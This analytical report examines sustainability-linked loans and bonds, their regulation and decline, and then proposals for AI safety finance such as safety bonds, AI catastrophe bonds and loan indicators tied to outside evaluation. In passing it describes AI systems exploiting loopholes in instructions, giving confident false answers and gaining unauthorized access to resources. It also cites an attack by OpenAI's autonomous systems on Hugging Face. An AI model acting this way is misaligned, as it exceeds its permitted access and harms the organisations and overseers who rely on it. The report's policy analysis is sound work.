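| Arrangement | Example | Who pays | Who gains | Who has reason to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up | Repsol's bond | Issuer, after a miss | Investors | Investors |
| Payment to a charity or project | Barceló's football school | Company, after a miss | The project | The project, if the contract gives it rights |
| Step-down | The discount on Evoqua's loan | Lenders, after a success | Borrower | Lenders |
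| Two-way terms | Uruguay's bond | Government after a miss, investors after a success | The other side | Both sides |
| Donor-funded reward | A proposed bond for development banks | Guarantor and investors, after a success | Borrower, and investors if the guarantee is valuable enough | Guarantor |
| Money set aside | A loan with a sustainability fund | Borrower after a miss, lenders after a success | Projects the fund supports | Whoever controls the fund |

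Barceló, a Spanish hotel company, will pay for a football school in Uganda if it misses its targets, according to Economía Digital's *El coste de no ser sostenible para Barceló* (2026). The company aims to cut carbon dioxide emissions per stay by 3.4% and to increase its contributions to foundations by 5%. The penalty is an odd one for missing the second target, because Barceló would have to give to one good cause for giving too little to others. It might even get good publicity for funding the school, which companies seldom get for paying their bondholders more.

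If the penalty goes to charity, investors have no reason to hope that the company misses its target, but they also have no financial reason to enforce the contract. That could matter when the company has a plausible excuse, as Enel did. Euromoney reports that Enel chose not to use a clause that would have let it change its baseline. Enel had sold 30 sustainability-linked bonds and wanted the same investors to buy more. Investors who stood to receive nothing might have objected less if Enel had used the clause.

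Paying the penalty to a charity also costs the company more on average. If the example company has a 39% chance of missing its target, the expected penalty is about 1 million euros. Investors who would receive the penalty should pay about 1 million euros more for the bond, which offsets that expected cost. The company gets no such offset if the penalty goes to a charity. The extra cost is largest for companies with demanding targets, since they are the most likely to miss, so paying a charity could discourage the most ambitious issuers.

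Step-downs, like step-ups, leave investors better off financially if the borrower misses its targets. When Evoqua meets its targets, its lenders lose up to 175,000 dollars a year in interest. The main difference from a step-up is that the lenders can say they paid for an improvement. They also have good reason to check a claimed success, because they lose money if the claim is false.

Two-way terms can make the conflict larger. Uruguay's bond has two indicators, and each can raise or lower the coupon by 15 basis points. A fund holding 10 million dollars of the bond would therefore earn 60 basis points, or 60,000 dollars a year, more under the worst environmental result than under the best. On an ordinary bond with a 25 basis point step-up, the difference would be 25,000 dollars. The two-way terms are fairer to Uruguay because it can earn a discount as well as owe a penalty, but its taxpayers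 would pay for a missed target even though climate change harms them too.

Supporters usually defend such terms as a way to hold governments to their promises. David and Erlandsson (2025) argue in *Sustainability-Linked Bonds and Credit Enhancement* that these terms can extend a commitment beyond the next election, because a government that abandons the policy may raise its country's borrowing costs. A late test weakens this effect, since the politicians who dropped the policy may have left office by then.

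David and Erlandsson also propose a bond that could give investors a reason to want the borrower to meet its target. If it does, the coupon falls, and an outside guarantor starts to cover part of the investors' losses in a default. Suppose a development bank has 500 million dollars of debt and its coupon falls by 50 basis points, which costs investors 2.5 million a year. If the guarantee saves them an expected 3 million a year in default losses, they are 500,000 a year better off when the bank meets its target. A donor that wants the environmental result could provide the guarantee.

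The proposal includes a case study of the Development Bank of Rwanda, which in 2023 became the first national development bank to sell a sustainability-linked bond. The arrangement would shift the conflict of interest rather than end it, because the borrower and its investors would both gain from an exaggerated result. The guarantor would therefore need to choose the verifier or at least have access to the data. Donors might also reward progress that would have happened anyway.

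A loan can instead set its margin changes aside for sustainability spending. On the example loan, the borrower would put 250,000 euros a year into a fund if it missed its targets. If it met them, it would put in the 250,000 euros it saved on interest. The lenders would no longer profit when the borrower missed its targets, though they would still earn less interest when it met them. The borrower's incentive would be weak, because it would put the same amount into the fund either way. If it controlled the fund, it could also spend the money on equipment it had already planned to buy, in which case the penalty would cost it nothing.

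When the public bears most of the harm, a split payment might work better than any of these. On the example bond, 90% of the 2.5 million euro penalty could go to an independent fund that tries to reduce the harm, and 10% to investors. An investor holding 10 million euros of the bond would then receive 5,000 euros from a miss instead of 50,000, too little to give it much reason to hope for one. Together, the bondholders would still have 250,000 euros at stake, enough to pay for a challenge to a doubtful result. The contract could also give the independent fund the right to see the verifier's report and demand payment, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on the bondholders alone.

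## How did regulators and market bodies respond to charges of greenwashing?

Regulators have mostly left the market to reform itself. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) criticised sustainability-linked loans in 2023 but decided not to regulate them. Trade associations tightened their voluntary principles, and the EU gave bond issuers optional disclosure templates. Targets seem to have improved since then, but companies are signing far fewer deals.

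### What did the FCA find?

After a year of critical press coverage, the FCA questioned banks and others in the loan market in March and April 2023. It published its findings that June in a letter to heads of sustainable finance, *Review of the Sustainability-Linked Loans (SLL) Market* (2023). One firm considered only 30% of 250 loans completed in 2022 "fit for purpose" and thought that half had indicators that weren't robust. The FCA didn't publish its own count.

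The letter also describes weak incentives for borrowers. For companies with strong credit ratings, it gives the same interest rate adjustments of 2.5 to 5 basis points cited earlier. On a loan of 20 million euros, 2.5 basis points is 5,000 euros a year, which is unlikely to cover the cost of an outside check. For riskier borrowers, the FCA saw adjustments of 25 to 30 basis points, well above the 7.5 to 15 that Slaughter and May considered typical. The FCA found no sign that adjustments had grown since the market began, even though interest rates had risen sharply.

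Besides the staff pay incentives, banks had a reason to accept weak targets because they typically counted these loans towards their public sustainable finance goals. Several banks also suggested that their relationship with a borrower could matter more than the borrower's sustainability record.

Many of the people the FCA consulted wanted more prescriptive rules to make the market more trustworthy, and several banks called for uniform disclosure and independent monitoring. But the FCA said it had no plans for regulatory standards or a code of conduct, because it doesn't regulate this market directly and thought the LMA's newly revised loan principles had already dealt with some of the problems. This left reform to the LMA, a trade association whose members earn money from the loans, though the FCA promised to reconsider if necessary.

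The FCA was more positive two years later. In *The sustainability-linked loans market* (2025), it reported that borrowers had moved from long lists of unconnected targets to two or three that mattered to their business. Large loans increasingly had several banks advising on the targets, which led to more debate about whether the targets were ambitious enough. Some banks had refused to arrange loans with unambitious targets, and a few loans had lost their label. The staff who arranged a loan usually had no say in whether it counted towards the bank's sustainable finance goal, which reduced the conflict of interest.

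However, margin adjustments remained minimal, and the cost of reporting and outside checks still kept many smaller companies out. The evidence that targets had improved came largely from the banks themselves, through conversations and a sample of their lending procedures. The FCA gave no new figure to compare with the 30% from 2022, so it is hard to say how much the loans had improved.

### Which of the new rules are compulsory?

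The trade associations have revised their principles and guidance several times since 2022. The principles are still voluntary, so "required" in the table means that a loan that follows them must include the term.

| Subject | Change | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Indicator must fit the borrower's overall sustainability strategy (2025) | Loans | Required |
| Relevance | Core indicators separated from secondary ones | Bonds | Advice |
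| Ambition | Target must go beyond business as usual and legal requirements (introduced 2023, clearly mandatory from 2025) | Loans | Required |
| Verification | A qualified outsider must check any result that could change the loan's terms (2025) | Loans | Required |
| Verification | Outside opinion before signing | Loans and bonds | Advice |
| Timing | Borrower must report at least once a year (2025) | Loans | Required |
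| Timing | At least one target tested before the issuer can repay early (2022) | Bonds | Advice |
| Loss of label | Loan should lose its label if the parties never set targets for later years (2023) | Loans | Advice |
| Loss of label | More grounds for lenders to vote on removing the label (2026) | Loans | Binding if in the contract |

The 2025 changes made less difference in practice than their wording suggests. *2025 updates to the Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles*, by Slaughter and May, describes them as mostly clarifications, because most lenders already insisted on ambitious targets and outside verification. The firm also expects lenders to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, so the distinction between requirements and recommendations matters less than it appears to in the table.

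Some revisions loosened the principles. The LMA removed ESG ratings from its guidance in 2023, then allowed them again in 2025 with new conditions, despite the problems with ratings described earlier. It also clarified that borrowers don't need a new target every year if they have a strong reason for a longer period, such as rebuilding a factory. That is sensible for heavy industry, but it weakens loans' advantage over bonds, which is frequent testing.

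The bond principles changed less. ICMA updated its guidance on indicators, credible targets and reporting in September 2023, according to Linklaters' *ICMA updates to the Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles Q&A*. In June 2024 it revised the principles and added indicators for biodiversity, water and the reuse of materials to its list of examples, according to Cuatrecasas' *Updates to the Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles and Illustrative KPIs Registry* (2024).

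None of these revisions set a minimum penalty, so a loan can satisfy every requirement in the table with an adjustment of 2.5 basis points. The 2025 loan principles allow a missed target to change the borrower's rights as well as its interest rate. For example, lenders could refuse to let the borrower draw more of the loan. Slaughter and May know of no British or European loan that does this.

The LMA's most recent changes are to its model contract clauses. Pinsent Masons' *Sustainability-linked loans provisions updated by the LMA*, a law firm's account of the August 2026 version, lists three new grounds for lenders to vote on removing a loan's label:

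- The borrower breaches its sustainability terms for a "prolonged period", which the parties define themselves.
- It repeatedly fails to send the lenders a certificate of its results.
- The parties can't agree on new targets after an event such as a merger.

The same clauses confirm that breaking a sustainability term is not by itself a default under the contract's general provisions. This makes a missed report less likely to trigger early repayment of the borrower's other loans. Losing the label is still the most serious sanction, although it can save the borrower money, as explained earlier.

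The LMA also tightened its approach to "sleeping" loans, which the parties sign before choosing targets. The 2025 guidance requires the borrower to explain the delay, show lenders its existing sustainability strategy and agree on a deadline for setting targets, no more than 12 months after signing. Under the 2026 clauses, the loan can lose its sustainability-linked label if the parties miss that deadline. Whitmore, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks this partly answers the FCA's concerns about companies advertising such loans too early.

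### What has the EU done?

The EU created an official label for green bonds in 2023, but didn't extend it to sustainability-linked bonds. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) instead offers issuers of sustainability-linked bonds two voluntary disclosure templates, one for use before the sale and one for reports afterwards. Both ask the issuer to explain why it chose its indicators, how ambitious they are, how it calculates them and how the coupon can change. The Commission published the templates in the EU's official journal in July 2025, according to Linklaters' *EU Green Bond Regulation voluntary pre and post issuance disclosure templates*.

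If an issuer uses the second template, a national regulator supervises it until the bond matures. This supervision makes the disclosure more credible, but it also gives a cautious issuer a reason to avoid the template. The regulation defines sustainability-linked bonds by their environmental objectives, so it would not cover a bond tied only to affordable housing or AI safety.

The EU has also moved towards compulsory disclosure through its rules on prospectuses, the legal documents that describe a bond to investors. In February 2026 the Commission published draft rules, which it intended to apply from 5 June. Under the draft, an issuer must explain its indicators, targets and calculation methods, and give investors enough information to compare the targets with scientific benchmarks for its industry. It must also explain how early repayment could affect the bond's sustainability performance.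 Linklaters' *EU Prospectus Regulation* (2026) points out that the issuer must disclose whether it will publish information after the sale, but doesn't have to publish any.

These rules would help investors spot a target the issuer has already nearly met, or a call option that could cancel the penalty. They wouldn't prevent either one, since a company could still sell a bond with an easy target as long as it described the target accurately.

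The regulation requires the Commission to report by 21 December 2026 on whether sustainability-linked bonds need regulating, and to propose a law if appropriate. The report did not appear to be out by early December.

De Witte's November brief for the Florence School of Banking and Finance sets out what the Commission has to weigh. The main argument for an official label is the problem described earlier, that investors can't easily recognise demanding targets, and the market probably won't solve it unaided. De Witte gives four arguments against:

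- A label can't supply the missing carbon price, as mentioned earlier.
- The fixed cost of a label is hardest on small issuers.
- Companies may turn to loans, where they can make their commitments in private.
- The EU's other rules on sustainable finance don't yet take account of these bonds.

De Witte concludes that extending the green bond label is hard to justify for now, but that the case could strengthen as carbon pricing spreads and climate risks cost companies more. The Commission could prepare by setting out what evidence would justify a label, above all evidence that it would change how issuers and investors behave.

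That is a reasonable test, because there is little evidence that the existing bonds change behaviour. The objection about small issuers is weaker if the label is optional, since they could still sell bonds without it, though investors might come to distrust those bonds. The objection about loans is more serious, because a company that found the bond rules too demanding could take out a loan instead, which reveals less to the public. Its bond would then disappear from the statistics without any improvement in its conduct.

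### Why did the market shrink?

Sales of sustainability-linked bonds in the EU peaked in 2021 and have since fallen by more than two-thirds. In 2025 these bonds accounted for about 14 billion euros, or about 0.8%, of the 1.8 trillion euros that EU issuers raised in bonds, according to de Witte. Green bonds made up 15.8%.

Sustainability-linked loans held up longer than bonds. They made up almost three-quarters of sustainable lending worldwide in 2024, according to the LMA. But Slaughter and May's *FCA publishes letter on sustainability-linked loan market* cites data showing that global volumes have fallen since 2023, and Byrne reported that the number of new loans dropped sharply in 2025. Loans may have lasted longer because most large companies need a bank credit line anyway, and adding a private target to one is easier than selling a public bond.

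Stricter scrutiny can't have started the decline in bonds, because the FCA's letter and the main revisions to the loan principles came after the 2021 peak, but it could have prolonged it. Scrutiny may better explain the fall in loan volumes, which began in the same year that the LMA tightened its principles and the FCA published its criticisms. But borrowers also faced higher interest rates by then, so timing alone doesn't show whether scrutiny or rates mattered more.

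Higher interest rates discouraged all kinds of borrowing in 2022 and 2023, but they don't explain why sustainability-linked bonds did so much worse than other sustainable debt. Quarterly figures in the *ESG Finance Report* (2026) by AFME, a trade body for European banks, add up to about 760 billion euros of labelled bonds and loans of all kinds in Europe in 2021, 613 billion in 2023 and 695 billion in 2024. The total therefore rose in 2024, while IEEFA found that new sustainability-linked bonds fell by 49%.

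The same figures are evidence against a political explanation, at least in Europe. Opposition to sustainable investing, which has been strongest in the United States, should have hurt green bonds too, but the European total was around 687 billion euros in 2025, only about 10% below its 2021 level. Politics may explain more of the decline among American borrowers.

The small benefit to borrowers is the most convincing explanation for the decline in bonds. Once the label premium disappeared in 2022, a company had to pay for reviews and risk embarrassment in return for almost nothing. A green bond also needs reviews, but it doesn't set a public target that the company can miss. The same explanation is plausible for loans, whose discounts were always small, but it doesn't explain why the loan market grew so large. Banks' eagerness to count the loans towards their own goals may have contributed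 more to that growth than the discounts did.

### Did stricter standards improve the deals?

The FCA accepts that higher standards may reduce lending in the short term by removing badly designed loans. That would raise the average quality even if no borrower set itself a harder target. For example, one firm considered 75 of the 250 loans from 2022 fit for purpose. If 100 of the others had never been signed, the share of good loans would have risen from 30% to 50%, but their number would still have been 75.

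Some evidence also points to real improvement. The FCA found that some banks worked with borrowers they had turned away so that later loans would meet the standard. The growth in food companies' bonds with credible climate targets, mentioned earlier, was in the amount of such debt as well as its share. But nobody has published a count of well-designed loans before and after 2023, which would be needed to separate the effect of better targets from that of fewer weak deals.

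Good borrowers may have left the market along with the bad ones. A company with a demanding target is more likely to miss it, and so has more to fear from publicity. The FCA has tried to reduce that fear. In *Raising standards in transition finance*, Kedzierski (2025), its head of department for sustainable finance, told lenders that they shouldn't automatically treat a missed target as a failure. Some borrowers that missed their targets have kept the sustainability terms when they refinanced, though these tend to be frequent users of such debt.

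Bond issuers may be drawing a different lesson. After they missed targets in 2025, IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* expected them to set "more realistic" ones, which could attract companies back to the market. This would be an improvement if the new targets still took effort to reach, but if companies expected to meet them anyway, sales could recover while the bonds became less useful.

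## Should AI safety finance pay for specified work, price performance, or insure against disaster?

A contract meant to make AI development safer could take three forms. A use-of-proceeds bond would require the developer to spend the money on specified safety or security work. Performance-linked debt would let the developer spend the money freely but change the interest rate according to how the developer behaved. A catastrophe bond would set investors' money aside to pay for the damage if a defined disaster happened.

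| | Use-of-proceeds bond | Performance-linked debt | Catastrophe bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the contract fixes | What the developer spends the money on | The price of missing a safety target | Which disaster leads to a payout |
| Can the developer spend the money? | Yes, on the listed work | Yes, on anything | No, a separate company holds it |
| Who loses under the contract if the developer is unsafe? | Nobody | The developer | Investors, if a disaster follows |
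| Existing model | Green bonds | Sustainability-linked loans and bonds | Bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes |

### Would earmarked money pay for extra safety work?

Suppose an AI developer plans to spend $300 million of its own cash on safety next year and $2 billion on making its models more capable. It then sells a $200 million safety bond and spends all the money on safety research, as the contract requires.

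| Millions of dollars | Without the bond | With the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work paid for by the bond | 0 | 200 |
| Safety work paid for with the developer's cash | 300 | 100 |
| Total safety work | 300 | 300 |
| Capability research | 2,000 | 2,200 |

Because money is interchangeable, the bond let the developer move 200 million dollars of its own cash to capability research while doing no more safety work than before. A reviewer could still trace every dollar of the bond to a safety project and find nothing wrong.

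Green bonds have the same problem. Breitenfellner and Gohm (2025), in *Additionality*, give the example of a company that sells a green bond to build wind turbines it would have built anyway. The bond then has no additional effect, even though the turbines are green. They cite a review of seven major green bond standards, none of which formally required issuers to assess or disclose whether the money changed anything.

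In *Green Bonds*, Lam and Wurgler (2024) compared the projects funded by green bonds with what the issuers had done before. They took the first green bond from each American company or public authority in their sample, reasoning that it was the most likely to pay for something new. They could fully trace the money from 60 corporate bonds, worth $33 billion, and 95 municipal bonds, worth $8.6 billion.

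| Use of the money | Corporate | Municipal |
|---|---|---|
| Refinancing ordinary debt | 30% | 45% |
| Buying a green asset from another owner | 3% | 2% |
| Expanding a project already under way | 32% | 26% |
| New project of a kind the issuer had done before | 33% | 25% |
| New project with a novel green feature | 2% | 2% |

The 2% figure is less damning than it looks, because novelty isn't the same as additionality. A company's twentieth wind farm might depend on the bond, and a novel pilot scheme might have gone ahead without it. The refinancing figures are more of a problem, since that money replaced old debt with new debt under a green label. Investors didn't seem to mind, judging by Lam and Wurgler's comparison of 20 municipal green bond offerings with ordinary bonds that the same issuer sold on the same day. The yields were identical in 13 cases, and the small differences in the rest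 were unrelated to how new the projects were.

*The carbon footprint of green bonds* (Pyrgiotakis, Sette and Diaz-Rio Varez, 2025) makes the best case for green bonds. It examined 280 European bonds project by project and estimated that each million euros invested avoided about 271 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, while the projects themselves emitted about 27. The money from a bond averaged only 3% of the issuer's size, which may explain why studies of whole firms disagree about whether emissions fall after a company issues a green bond.

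However, "avoided" here means compared with a world without the project. A wind farm that the company would have paid for with ordinary debt gets the same score as one that needed the bond. The researchers do subtract the share of a project that already had other financing, but that doesn't show what the company would have done without the green label. (Two of the three work for MainStreet Partners, the firm that supplied the project data.)

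Banks may be a partial exception. *Catalysts for change* (2025), from the German economic research institute ZEW, reports that after European banks began selling green bonds, they made more sustainability-linked loans, especially to new clients. Emissions fell only among borrowers that were already greener than others.

A safety bond would also give the developer very little subsidy. The developer has to repay the 200 million dollars, so it gains only the lower interest rate that the label might earn. For green bonds, the estimates that Pyrgiotakis and colleagues review range from no reduction to about 8 basis points. At 8 basis points, the developer would save 160,000 dollars a year, barely enough to pay for one researcher.

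The contract could prevent the switch in the example by requiring total safety spending of at least 500 million dollars, so that the bond had to add to the 300 million already planned. But the developer knows its plans better than investors do and could understate them. It could also relabel ordinary product work as safety. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

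Someone would also have to list the eligible work. Issuers that use the EU's green bond label must put at least 85% of the money into activities that meet the EU's official definitions of green, according to REGlobal's *European green bonds*. AI safety has no comparable list. Even with one, borrowers might choose the work that is easiest to label. IEEFA's *European banks' green bond gap* warns that banks' pools of eligible assets may reflect what is readily available to earmark rather than where investment is most urgent. An AI developer would probably find it easier to earmark a secure server room than open-ended research into whether its models deceive people.

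Earmarking makes more sense for a borrower that has no capability research to move its cash into, such as an independent testing laboratory. Such a borrower's difficulty would be earning enough from testing to repay the debt.

### What does green debt for AI data centres pay for?

The AI industry already borrows heavily under sustainability labels. Data-centre developers have raised $186 billion of sustainable debt since late 2022, according to a Sustainable Fitch analysis cited in OneStop ESG's *AI Data Centres Have Issued $186 Billion in Green Debt*. S&P Global (2026) found that every green bond issued by an American property investment trust in 2025 came from a data-centre owner.

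The conditions on this debt are environmental. *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers* (Venkataraman, 2026) describes the main operating measure as power usage effectiveness, a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The world average is about 1.54, so cooling and other overheads add about 54% to the computers' energy use. Water is the other main concern, and cooling systems that use less of it need more electricity. A coalition described by WorldGBC, a network of green building councils, is drafting common criteria for data centres that cover energy, carbon, water, waste, biodiversity and community impact. A data centre could meet all of these criteria while a tenant used it to train a dangerous model.

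QTS, a data-centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, sold a $4.6 billion green bond in April 2026 for a campus in Georgia where Microsoft is a tenant. QTS's financing framework limits the money to three categories of green project, according to the *Second Party Opinion QualityTech LP* (2026). But Hoodline's *Wall Street's $4.6 Billion Green Bet Lands in Fayetteville's Backyard* (2026) reports that the bond was meant to refinance the credit used to build the campus and free up capital for more development. The bond may therefore have helped pay for whatever QTS builds next, even if it complied with the framework.

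Cheaper borrowing doesn't seem to be the main reason data-centre developers use green debt. According to OneStop ESG, Jonathan Schildkraut of Compass Datacenters told Bloomberg that green debt had saved the company only a few basis points. Todd Cort, who researches sustainable finance at Yale, called the trend largely reputational and political. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects in 2025, so a green label may help a developer get permission to build.

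Some of these companies use both kinds of debt. AirTrunk, an Australian data-centre operator, raised a green loan of 4.25 billion Australian dollars from 32 lenders for a campus in Sydney (Tjaardstra, 2026, *AirTrunk taps green loan for Sydney data centre campus buildout*). In July it also expected to raise 4 to 5 billion US dollars through sustainability-linked loans. Lenders to the AI industry are therefore familiar with both formats. But a data-centre owner doesn't decide how its tenants test or release their models, so a safety clause would have to be in the AI developer's own debt.

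### What would performance-linked debt bind?

Performance-linked debt avoids the problem of interchangeable money, because it doesn't matter which dollar paid for the improvement. If the developer in the example moved cash away from safety and missed its target as a result, it would pay more interest. The developer would also be free to find a cheaper way to meet the target.

The weakness of pricing performance is that the borrower helps choose which indicators affect the price. *Sustainability-linked finance* (Resendiz, Ranger and Mahul, 2025) compared 701 sustainability-linked loans and bonds with the borrowers' sustainability reports. The 395 companies reported 2,619 indicators relevant to coping with climate change, but only 511, or 19.5%, were in their debt contracts. For indicators purely about adapting to a changing climate, the share was 0.5%. Resendiz and colleagues blame a lack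 of standard, verifiable benchmarks more than a lack of data. An AI developer could likewise publish dozens of test results but tie its borrowing costs only to the few tests it is most confident of passing.

### How would an AI catastrophe bond work?

A catastrophe bond is closer to insurance than to a loan. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes one for harms too large and too unfamiliar for ordinary insurers, such as an AI-directed cyberattack that badly damages a power grid. It would work as follows:

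1. The developer sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells the bond to investors.
2. The vehicle keeps the investors' money as collateral, usually in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
3. The developer pays investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined disaster happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and investors lose that money.
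5. If no such disaster happens before the bond matures, investors get their money back.

The event that releases the collateral is called the trigger. It could be a court award of damages, which is accurate but slow. It could be a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources, which is quick to establish but may not match the harm. Or it could be total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about whose system was to blame but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. The commentary suggests combining the first two, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

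A catastrophe bond can leave victims with nothing after a real disaster if the event falls just outside the bond's wording. A poor match between trigger and damage has already caused trouble in cyber insurance. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), which raised the idea of catastrophe bonds for AI, cites the CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update crashed computers around the world.

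AI Frontiers would reward safer developers by tying a coupon surcharge to a Catastrophic Risk Index. This would be a standard, independent score of each developer's safety practices, similar to a credit rating. An industry consortium or standards authority could build it from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

The price estimate starts from an assumed loss of 2% of the collateral in an average year. Investors want much more than that for taking an unfamiliar risk, so the commentary adds four to six times the expected loss:

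2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five large developers each paid about 10 million dollars a year, the total of 50 million would support roughly 350 to 500 million dollars of cover. According to the commentary, this is a starting point, and the market could reach 3 to 5 billion dollars within years. But the initial estimate is based on what developers might be willing to pay, not on how much damage a disaster would do. Shared equally, it comes to 70 to 100 million dollars for each developer, which would cover little of the damage from an attack on a power grid.

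### Would the cover make developers more careful?

Insurance can make the insured party less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. The index is supposed to prevent this, and the proposal depends on how well it does.

Suppose a developer has 100 million dollars of cover and a 2% chance each year of a disaster that uses all of it. The cover costs 10 to 14 million dollars a year, or five to seven times the expected loss. Better security would halve the chance of disaster to 1%. If the index reflects the improvement, the price also halves, and the developer saves 5 to 7 million a year. If it doesn't, the developer saves nothing on the covered damage, because investors would bear that loss. A developer with no cover, but fully liable for the damage, would save an expected 1 million a year. Cover tied to an accurate index would therefore give the developer several times more incentive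 to improve security than having no cover, but if the index didn't reflect the improvement, the cover would remove that incentive.

Correcting a bad index from experience would take a long time. If the 2% estimate is right, a three-year bond has a 94% chance of ending without a payout, and the chance is still 83% for a developer three times as dangerous. Sustainability-linked bonds at least produce a result on a known date.

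Investors would also have reason to hesitate, because they could lose money on the bonds and on their AI shares at the same time. Many funds like to hold hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, but a serious AI disaster would probably bring down the shares of AI companies. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they couldn't estimate the risk.

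### What if the developer writes the trigger?

Another 2026 proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would let the developer define the disaster that triggers a payout. It concerns today's systems more than future catastrophes. Its examples include an AI that exploits loopholes in its instructions or keeps giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Investors' money would sit in escrow and go to victims if the chosen event occurred. The case for letting developers choose is that nobody can list every way an AI system might misbehave, and a fixed list would soon go out of date. Auditors would rate each developer's risk management and its choice of trigger, and investors would demand a higher return if they disliked either.

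A simple economic model supports the proposal. The AI system's impact, Z, can be good (positive) or bad (negative). Investors believe that it has an average of μ and a spread of s, and they lose everything if it falls to a trigger level τ or below. Under the bell-shaped (logistic) distribution in the model, the chance of that is

p = 1/(1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Investors will hold the bond only if it is as attractive as a safe asset. If r is what a dollar in the safe asset grows to, R is what a dollar in the bond grows to when there is no payout, and a measures how much investors dislike risk, then

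(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

For investors who care only about the average return, this simplifies to R = r/(1 − p). The table uses this version, with a safe return of 4%. Investors who dislike risk would want a higher R.

| | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | Return investors need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Safer system | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
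| Less predictable system | 0 | 2 | −4 | 11.9% | 18.1% |
| More extreme trigger | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.2% | 4.3% |

In the model, investors accept a lower return when they expect the system to do more good on average (the second row). They also accept a lower return when they are more certain about its effects (the first row compared with the third), unless they already expect an impact worse than the trigger. According to the proposal, developers would therefore have a financial reason to reduce risk and disclose more.

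Both results depend on what investors believe, and the model doesn't show how they would come to believe the truth. It also assumes that disclosure narrows the spread without changing the average, but real disclosure can contain bad news. A developer that reported a dangerous flaw in its system might raise its own borrowing costs, so it would have a reason to disclose selectively.

The last row shows a more basic problem. In the model, investors accept a lower return when the trigger is narrower, because they are less likely to lose their money. According to the proposal, they would demand a higher return if the trigger were too narrow. A vague trigger might worry them, but a precise one that almost never applied would suit both them and the developer. The victims would want a broader trigger, but they have no part in the negotiation.

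### How do these proposals compare with sustainability-linked debt?

An AI risk bond with an extreme trigger resembles a sustainability-linked bond with an easy target. In both cases the issuer proposes the terms, knows more than the buyers, and can advertise a commitment it will probably never have to pay for. A common set of triggers would reduce this problem, but it would give up the flexibility that the proposal presents as an advantage.

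Both AI proposals also depend on outside assessors. Under the AI risk bond proposal, auditors would certify that the developer follows good risk-management practice, rather than try to predict what an AI system will do. Investors would rely on the resulting ratings and on market prices. This is somewhat circular, since prices contain useful information only if some investors have looked beyond the ratings. The JBS sale is a warning, because investors placed large orders despite the reviewer's criticisms.

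The proposal does more to address the problem of paid auditors than the sustainability-linked market has. A neutral body could assign auditors in rotation from an approved list, and an oversight board could check a random sample of their reports. Auditors would not be allowed to sell advice to developers they audit.

The biggest difference is what investors stand to lose. A fund with 10 million euros of the sustainability-linked bond in the earlier examples gains 50,000 euros if the company misses its target, while a fund with the same amount in a catastrophe bond could lose all 10 million in a disaster. The catastrophe bond fund therefore has a far stronger reason to study the developer before buying, and no reason to hope for failure. After a disaster, though, it would have a reason to argue that the trigger hadn't been met, which would set its interests against the victims'.

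Catastrophe cover also can't replace a loan, because the developer never gets to spend the collateral. But a lender could combine the two. Resendiz and colleagues give the example of a food company that earns an interest discount by holding drought insurance. A lender could similarly charge an AI developer less if the developer held a minimum amount of disaster cover. The lender could use the price of that cover as an outside estimate of how dangerous the developer was, but only if whoever set the price could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. The lender would also have to specify the trigger itself, or the developer could buy cheap cover against something that would almost never happen.

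## What could a safety-linked loan measure, and who could check it?

A lender can't tie an interest rate to "safety" in general, because safety has no unit like grams of carbon dioxide. It has to pick something narrower, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release. The troubles of sustainability-linked debt suggest six tests for a good indicator:

1. It is relevant to serious harm. JBS's indicator left out more than 90% of its emissions.
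2. The developer controls it. Enel missed its target after governments made it run its coal plants longer.
3. An outsider can check it. Most loan borrowers keep their results private.
4. It is hard to game. Tesco can lower its reported emissions by buying renewable energy certificates.
5. It stays meaningful from one model to the next. A developer may replace its best model several times during one loan.
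6. It does no harm if the developer pursues it too hard. A developer that earned a discount for having few accidents might stop looking for them.

No candidate passes all six. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Candidate | Relevant | In developer's control | Checkable | Hard to game | Stable | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
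| Incident reports within a fixed time | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only if incidents themselves cost nothing |
| Security standards met | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Share of spending on safety | Weakly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Scores on danger or alignment tests | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Compliance with own safety framework | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |

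### Which candidates come closest?

Outside evaluation works well as a loan measure because the developer decides whether to allow it and the evaluator can confirm that it happened. But an evaluation just before release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that developers use their models internally long before selling them, and that some of the worst risks may arise then. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. A loan contract should therefore require the evaluation before wide internal use.

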